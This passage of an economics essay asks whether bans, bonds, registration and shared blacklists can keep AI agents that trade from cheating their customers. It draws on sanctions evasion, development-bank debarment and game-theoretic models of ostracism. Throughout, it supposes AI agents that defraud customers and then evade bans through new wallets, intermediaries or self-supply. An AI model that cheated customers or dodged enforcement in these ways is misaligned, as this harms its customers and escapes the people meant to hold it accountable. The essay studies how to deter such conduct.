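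A freeze also reaches only the money the target holds at the time. American prosecutors described Garantex as a multibillion-dollar operation, so $28 million was a small part of what passed through it. An AI agent might lose far less. If it kept a dollar in its wallet and sent the rest of its earnings elsewhere, it would lose only the dollar and have to open another wallet. To hurt the principal, the issuer would have to find the wallet where the principal collects the earnings.

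Stablecoin issuers are poorly placed to find a banned agent because they know the customers who buy tokens from them but not everyone who receives the tokens later. In June 2026, US agencies proposed that issuers should have to identify only their direct customers. They provisionally rejected requiring checks on all holders because they considered it unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). In October, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, dropped proposed rules for wallets that people control themselves and for mixers, which pool different people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. It cited the government's deregulation policy (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*).

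In August 2026 the Treasury moved towards stricter rules elsewhere by proposing to extend liability under the US stablecoin law to exchanges, where many people turn tokens into ordinary money. The proposal leaves questions about coins from foreign issuers unresolved, according to Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026).

Even an issuer that could identify every wallet might not help enforce a private ban. Governments asked for the Garantex freeze as part of a criminal case. A group of shops that had banned an agent for failing to deliver could not make Circle freeze the agent's wallet without persuading a court or the police to act. Circle could accept complaints directly from shops, but dishonest competitors could then file false complaints to cut off an honest agent's money.

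### A token that Western issuers cannot freeze

The A7A5 token shows how much a banned group can do with its own currency. It was launched in January 2025 as part of A7, a payment network that the Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor and the Russian bank Promsvyazbank had started in 2024. The network consists of hundreds of companies in third countries that process payments for Russian clients, according to Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7 a 'significant transnational criminal organization'* (2026). A Kyrgyz company issues the token, so Circle and Tether cannot freeze it.

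EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) reports that FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion in transactions in the A7A5 token between February 2025 and June 2026, while the bank's chairman put total turnover at about $140 billion. Neither figure measures how much trade the token made possible, because the same money can change hands many times.

Western governments then targeted the token's users and the companies around it. The United States sanctioned A7 and A7A5 in August 2025. Two months later the EU sanctioned the token's developer, its issuer and a large trading platform, and banned transactions in the token, according to *19th package of sanctions against Russia* from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In July 2026 the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Санкційна петля затягнулася* that trading in A7A5 had fallen by 96 per cent.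 FinCEN's running total cannot confirm this because it does not show how much of the trading was recent.

Sanctions could hurt A7A5, a rouble token, partly because its users wanted to exchange it for something else. *Episode 4*, a podcast from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that they used it to move from roubles into USDT, Tether's dollar token. Most foreign sellers have little use for a rouble token, so A7A5's holders still needed an exchange and, in many cases, USDT, which Tether could freeze.

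A currency that only AI agents used would have the same weakness as long as agents bought things from humans. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to deal with people and traditional businesses through channels that use ordinary currencies. In the example, an agent that earned 12 in such a currency might have to pay a fee to convert it to dollars. A fee of just over 11 per cent would bring u below 6.67, even if intermediaries added nothing to the price of computing power.

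An agent could avoid much of the fee by spending its earnings on inputs from other AI agents, but its principal would still have to pay to withdraw the profits.

### Could AI agents supply themselves?

A ban by human sellers would have little effect on an agent that could buy everything it needed from AI-run businesses. Those businesses would have to produce chips, electricity and the machines used to make them, as well as software. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends could lead to a global economy in which AI agents create value independently of human labour. They describe AI agents as "flexible" capital, able to take over many kinds of mental work, whereas earlier machines improved productivity in one or a few areas at a time.

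Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, extend the argument to physical work in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect AI systems first to make human workers more productive by directing them, and later to control robots that can replace them. Once robots can build factories and more robots, the number of human workers no longer limits how fast industry can grow. The argument relies on a plausible mechanism more than on observed cases, because past industrial growth always depended on human labour.

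In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Agriculture and manufacturing, for example, became far more productive but now make up a smaller share of rich economies, while activities that improve slowly make up a larger one. By the same reasoning, AI agents might handle almost every step of chip production and still depend on people for one essential step.

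Physical production also takes time and money. Epoch AI says companies already invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI, and thinks that producing chips much faster would require dramatic economic changes. That is an obstacle to self-sufficiency in the near future, but it does not refute Hadshar and Davidson, because they predict such changes.

Human ownership could last even if human labour became unnecessary. The five largest owners of computing power hold a rising share of it, and all five are companies with human shareholders. Tomašev and colleagues also describe AI agents as acting for people and organisations. Even if AI ran a chip factory entirely, a banned agent could not buy chips from it if the factory's human owners refused to sell. But the owners might not refuse, and one large cloud company that ignored bans could sell banned agents cheap computing power today.

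An agent can also be partly self-sufficient. Suppose the agent in the example can buy half of its computing power from AI suppliers at the normal price and must buy the rest through intermediaries. The break-even markup then doubles to about 67 per cent. If the agent needs intermediaries for only a tenth of its computing power, they would have to charge over four times the normal price for the ban to work.

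A ban could still work if the agent depended on humans for only a small part of its supply, as long as few people sold that part. If intermediaries charged the 300 per cent markup that Russia paid China for goods critical to weapons, the ban would work as long as the agent needed them for at least a ninth of its computing power. Banned agents could therefore still depend on human sellers after AI producers had taken over most of the supply, provided that what humans still controlled was hard to replace and expensive to get through an intermediary.

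## What could keep human bans effective, and at what cost?

A small change in payoffs may be enough to make a ban deter cheating again. In the running example, the trader gains 30 by cheating. If his outside option, u, is 7, he loses only 27 from a permanent ban, so he cheats. A community could make him honest again by adding 3 to what he loses or taking 3 off what he gains. If u is 9, he loses only 9 from the ban, and the community has to make up a difference of 21.

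Five remedies could fill this gap for an AI agent in the trader's position. The table shows how much of each remedy would be enough on its own.

| Remedy | What has to change | If u is 7 | If u is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for helping a banned agent | The agent's extra costs per period after a ban | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| AI markets that honour human bans | Share of AI customers who refuse the agent | 5 per cent | 26 per cent |
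| Registration of a liable principal | Other income per period that the principal would lose and could not replace | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Better terms for agents in good standing | Extra pay per period | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| A bond that a cheat forfeits | Size of the bond | 3 | 21 |

### Penalties for helping a banned agent

A community can threaten to punish anyone who deals with a banned agent, and intermediaries will then charge more to cover the risk. In the previous section's example, an agent that needed computing power worth 4 per period no longer gained by cheating once intermediaries charged a third extra, or 1.33. If the community has a 5 per cent chance per period of catching an intermediary, a penalty of about 27 would force it to charge that much. Banning an intermediary that earns 3 per period from the community would cost it 27 if it could not earn the money elsewhere. If it could replace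 half of those earnings, the ban would cost it 13.5, and a markup of 17 per cent would cover the risk. A growing AI market could offer such replacement income, and so weaken the threat against intermediaries as well as agents.

The United States tried this approach in December 2023, when it issued Executive Order 14114, threatening to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia then delayed or refused Russia-related payments. But Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid China for war-critical goods. Delays can hurt a buyer without raising prices, so the order may still have had some effect.

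Third parties can also support a ban in public and ignore it in practice. According to *The geometry of inconvenience and perverse equilibria in trade networks* (2025), the United Arab Emirates did this with US sanctions on Iran, and Britain did the same with sanctions on South Africa. A cloud company could promise to refuse banned agents but make little effort to find them. Harsher penalties would make such companies more careful, but they might also turn away unfamiliar agents that nobody has banned.

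### Bans that other markets honour

If employers in AI markets refused to hire agents that humans had banned, cheats would be less likely to find new work. In the example based on Greif's wage model, merchants stopped hiring when cheats could find work as easily as anyone else. If half the employers honoured the ban, the wage needed to keep an agent honest would fall from 2.64 to 1.51, and hiring would be worthwhile again.

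Five development banks already enforce each other's bans. Under the World Bank's *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions*, signed in 2010, a firm that one of them bans for fraud or corruption generally loses access to projects financed by all five. The agreement covers only public decisions with an initial ban of more than a year, made within ten years of the offence. Each bank must keep its investigators separate from those who decide the case. Before banning a firm, it must tell the firm about the allegations, let it respond and find that the misconduct more likely than not occurred.

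In the 2025 financial year, the World Bank recognised 20 debarments by other banks and notified them of 26 of its own, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Financial Nigeria's *World Bank debars Chinese state-owned company* reports that the World Bank debarred China National Technical Import & Export Corporation for 18 months over alleged fraud affecting projects in Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Maldives. That ban qualifies for recognition by the other banks. The banks clearly use the agreement, but the number of shared bans does not measure how much fraud it prevents.

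Similar procedures would help AI buyers, who can't easily tell a genuine warning from a competitor's attack now. But AI markets might not agree to them. The development banks share an interest in keeping dishonest contractors out, while a marketplace that takes a fee on every sale earns money from banned agents too. Even the banks can each decline to enforce a particular debarment for legal or institutional reasons, or leave the agreement.

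Those who stay out of a ban may even gain from it. Western leaders asked India to join the expanded sanctions on Russia, but India refused and bought far more Russian crude oil than before, at a discount, according to *Bystander on the Fence* (2026). Similarly, each market that honours a ban on an AI agent leaves that agent with fewer customers, so the agent may have to offer better terms to those that remain. The last few markets outside an agreement could therefore have the strongest reason to stay out.

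### A principal who cannot leave

An agent may be cheap to replace, but the company that runs it usually has more to lose. Customers can threaten that larger loss only if they know which company runs the agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for registering agents in tiers. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, the party responsible for deploying it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. The deployer would get legal protections as an incentive to register. The European Union already requires registration for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems.

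Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), consider a stricter rule that would require every contracting agent to have a registered person or organisation accountable for all its actions. They point out that the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. That limit matters more as users give agents broader instructions, such as "go make $1 million". Customers who ban a principal aren't bound by liability law, so they could punish him even where a court would not. But if he could not have prevented the offence, the threat of a ban would only make him more careful about which agents he uses.

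Registration fails if the registered principal is easy to replace. An owner could set up a company with no other business, let it take the blame and then start another, resetting the principal's identity instead of the agent's. The register would therefore have to identify the people who own such companies, and customers would have to check it.

Even a fully identified principal may not know what his agent is doing. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and courts could make it pay damages. Only AI systems with access to its secure digital certificate could act for it. Arbel and colleagues expect the systems in charge to share this access only with others that have the same goals, because a mistake could lose the A-corp resources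 that those systems need. A-corps that shared access with the wrong systems would tend to run out of money.

This would give an AI-run company something to lose beyond future trade. It would work against a cheat only if courts could seize the company's property, since savings they couldn't seize would help the company survive a ban. The AI managers would also have to care about what the company could do later. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they want the law to make A-corps mandatory.

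### Better pay

Paying agents more raises v, their income in good standing. If u is 7, an extra 0.33 per period is enough to deter cheating, but the community can't tell which agents would otherwise cheat, so it has to pay all of them. With 100 agents, it would spend an extra 33 per period even if only one would have cheated.

Paying agents more for each job deters theft better than giving them more business, because more business also gives them more to steal. In the earlier example from Gatta and colleagues, where the temptation grew with the agent's business, raising the fee from 6 to 7 per cent would keep an agent of any size honest. Higher fees won't work if AI markets match the increase, or if honest agents become so expensive that customers prefer to do without them.

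### A bond

A bond, or forfeitable deposit, can work however good the outside option is, because the agent cannot take the money with it to another market. The smallest sufficient bond is

b = g − [δ/(1−δ)](v − u),

or zero if the ban is already enough. If the agent could earn just as much elsewhere, so that the ban cost it nothing, a bond of 30 would still deter it.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes bonds in the form of computing time or credits, which increase what an agent can lose. The blockchain standard ERC-8183, which Gatta and colleagues describe, instead reduces what an agent can steal. The customer puts the payment into escrow, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets it or the customer gets it back. Both methods fail if whoever judges the work is dishonest or easy to fool.

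The formula leaves out the cost of tying up money in the bond, which makes honest trade less valuable. If that cost is 3 per cent per period, the bond must be 4.1 instead of 3. At 10 per cent, it must be 30, because an agent that gets almost no benefit from its money while it stays honest loses little by forfeiting it.

The bond must also be larger if cheats may escape detection. If customers catch only 80 per cent of cheats, it must rise from 3 to 10.5, because the rest avoid both the ban and the forfeit. *AgentCity* (2026) makes a similar adjustment and then triples the result as a safety margin. An agent handling a job worth $100,000 would have to lock up about $376,000, usually for a few hours or days. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, locking it up for three days would cost only about $310. Finding the $376,000 would be harder, so large bonds would favour agents with rich owners.

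### Why victims may keep quiet

Bans and bonds both depend on somebody reporting the offence. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) ask whether victims would want to report it. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times, and outsiders can't see when a pair meets or what happens. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of *a* lowers a person's own payoff by *a*² and raises the partner's by *a* + *a*². If both make that effort, each gains *a*. If only one does, the other gets *a* + *a*², so cheating brings an extra *a*².

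Let λ be the average number of times a pair meets per period, and r the rate at which players discount the future. If only the victim punishes, a player stays honest when

a² ≤ (λ/r)a,

so effort can be at most λ/r. If the third player always learned of the offence and joined in the punishment, effort could reach 2λ/r. With λ/r = 10, these limits are 10 and 20.

If Carol can learn that Ann cheated Bob only from Bob himself, Ann might meet Carol first and cheat her too. This lowers the limit from 20 to about 13.2, which is still above the limit of 10 when only one relationship is at stake. But Bob also has to be willing to tell Carol. Suppose he meets her after Ann has cheated him, and Carol doesn't know. If he tells her, both of them will shun Ann for good. Bob then has only his relationship with Carol left to lose, so she can trust him only up to an effort of 10. Cooperating with her at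 that level is worth 110 to him, including all their later meetings. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 13.2, and he can cheat her and gain about 188.

Bob therefore cheats Carol instead of warning her about Ann, even though he would gladly refuse to deal with Ann himself. Banning Ann removes one of his reasons to behave well, and he can profit from cheating as long as Carol doesn't know that. He tells the truth only if the agreed effort is no more than 10, which the players could have sustained without any collective ban.

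Ali and Miller prove that the same limit applies in larger groups. They consider a player whom everyone except his current partner has cheated. If the partner trusted him with more than bilateral punishment alone can support, he would hide what had happened and cheat. A real community where such widespread cheating almost never happens could probably tolerate some lies when it does, so permanent bans may work better in practice than the theorem suggests.

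Temporary bans give victims a better reason to report cheating than permanent bans do. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can expect to trade with her again. If he cheats Carol, he will be banned himself and may still be out when Ann comes back. In the model, each banned player returns at a random time, independently of the others. Ali and Miller prove that temporary bans can support more cooperation than permanent ones if r < 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of players. This requires at least four players, who must be patient enough (low r) or meet often enough (high λ). If all banned players returned at the same moment, temporary bans would do no better than bilateral punishment, because Bob could cheat Carol and still be back in time to trade with Ann.

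Public records can also make permanent bans work. If partners registered each meeting in advance, Carol would know that Bob had met Ann and could take his silence as a bad sign. But this requires evidence of what happened at the meeting. If the record proves only that they met, Ann and Bob can both claim that it went well. Payments on a public blockchain are closer to this kind of record, since they show when money moved but usually not whether the seller delivered anything.

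### Can human customers afford to tell the truth?

The problem disappears if buyers pay first. Ali and Miller found in their later work on markets that these buyers lose nothing by reporting a dishonest seller. One of their examples is eBay. Before it used PayPal, either side could cheat, and the ratings buyers and sellers gave each other were unreliable. Once payments went through PayPal, eBay no longer needed ratings of buyers. Buyers' ratings of sellers affect what sellers earn.

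A person who pays an AI agent in advance for data or computing is in the same position as an eBay buyer. Permanent bans should work fairly well there, as long as reporting takes little effort and the agent can't retaliate. On larger jobs, both sides can cheat, because the agent may spend money on computing before the customer pays, and the customer may then refuse to pay for good work. A customer who reports one agent may also make other agents less willing to trust him. Escrow would help by guaranteeing the customer's payment, so that only the agent could cheat.

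AI agents that both buy and sell would have more trouble keeping bans effective. Ali and Miller note that a trader who has been cheated as a buyer may keep quiet so that he can cheat when he next sells. Few x402 wallets appear to both buy and sell now. If more did, AI markets might need temporary bans where human customers could use permanent ones. An agreement to recognise each other's bans would then have to settle how long they last, which the development banks leave to the bank that imposed the ban.

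### A way back

A temporary ban also gives the banned agent a reason to stay interested in human trade. An agent that can never return has nothing more to lose from its human customers, and may as well cheat any who fail to recognise it. But forgiveness makes the first offence cheaper. If the community readmits a banned agent with probability ρ in each period, the ban costs the agent

δ(v − u)/(1 − δ(1−ρ)).

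In the running example, an average ban of only 4.5 periods is enough to deter an agent with no outside option from cheating. The average must rise to 18 periods if the outside option u is 5, and to 45 if u is 6. Above 6.67, even a permanent ban is too weak. As the AI market grows, the community therefore has less room to forgive banned agents, just as it has more need to give them a reason to return.

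Charging for readmission would reduce this conflict. If u is 6, returning is worth 4 per period, or 40 in present value. Suppose the community readmits the agent in the next period if it pays 35. The agent still gains 5 by returning, but the payment, discounted to the time of cheating, is 31.5, more than the 30 it would gain by cheating. The money could go to the victim. Ali and Miller construct a similar arrangement for three players, in which a cheat earns forgiveness by working while the partner makes no effort. They found it hard to extend to larger groups, where players may not all know who is guilty.

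The World Bank often makes readmission conditional. Mayer Brown describes debarment with conditional release as the most frequent outcome in the Bank's cases over the five financial years to 2025. The chance of readmission matters more when offences may be accidental, as they often could be with AI agents. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent should be blacklisted permanently for breaking one contract. They add that erasing old records can sometimes help a market, for example by keeping customers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories.

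### Bans that punish the wrong agent

Mistaken bans weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent agents. Suppose u is 5 and the community catches every cheat. A permanent ban then costs an agent 45 in expected future income, so it stays honest. But if the community also mistakenly bans each honest agent with a probability of 5 per cent per period, an agent can't count on keeping its place by staying honest. Cheating then costs it only about 29.5, so it cheats. Hearings and appeals may therefore make bans more effective by reducing mistakes, even though they let some guilty agents stay longer.

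People can also use the threat of a ban to extort money. Ali and Miller cite work by Barron and Guo in which a buyer threatens to accuse a seller falsely unless the seller provides something better. The most a seller would pay to avoid the accusation is what it would lose from exclusion, which is also the loss that deters it from cheating. In the running example, an agent with no outside option would pay up to 90, while one with an outside option of 6 would pay up to 36. Because a loss of 36 is enough to deter a theft of 30, a community that cut off every alternative would gain no further deterrence against that theft, but would increase both the harm from a mistaken ban and the amount a blackmailer could demand.

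Groups have also used exclusion against competitors who had cheated nobody. Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, argue that the main purpose of medieval merchant guilds was to monopolise trade, whereas Greif and his colleagues portrayed them as protecting traders from dishonest rulers. Most guilds operated in their own towns, where the ruler let them shut non-members out of certain kinds of business in return for regular payments. Without a guild, he would have needed tax collectors, who understood local trade better than he did and could keep part of the revenue. The guild could pay him in advance and recover the money from its monopoly. In Bruges, the local guild obliged foreign merchants to trade through its members.

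A guild's monopoly also raised v for its members, at the expense of their customers and of the merchants they excluded. Guilds may well have used their power to exclude both to punish real offences, such as dishonesty by members, and to protect their own profits from competition. Dessí and Ogilvie doubt that guilds were much good at disciplining rulers, because rival merchants often kept trading, as the Genoese and Venetians did when the merchants of Pisa boycotted Sicily in 1137. But Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a boycott by a large enough guild could have had some effect, and Bruges did eventually give in to the Hansa.

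Human workers or established AI companies could similarly accuse cheaper AI agents of misconduct to keep them out. An independent hearing would make this harder, and so would a rule that only an agent's paying customers could report it. If an accused agent can also sell its services in other markets, its rivals gain less by excluding it, and customers who think the ban unfair can still find it.

Frequent bans can strengthen those other markets. As Western countries cut off war-critical exports to Russia, China's share of Russia's imports of these goods rose from 25–30 per cent to 75–85 per cent, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Each banned AI agent could likewise bring its skills and customers to an AI market, and in Kranton's model a larger market attracts more traders. Mistaken bans would help such a market most, because they would send it honest sellers, while a market full of cheats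 gives others little reason to trade there.
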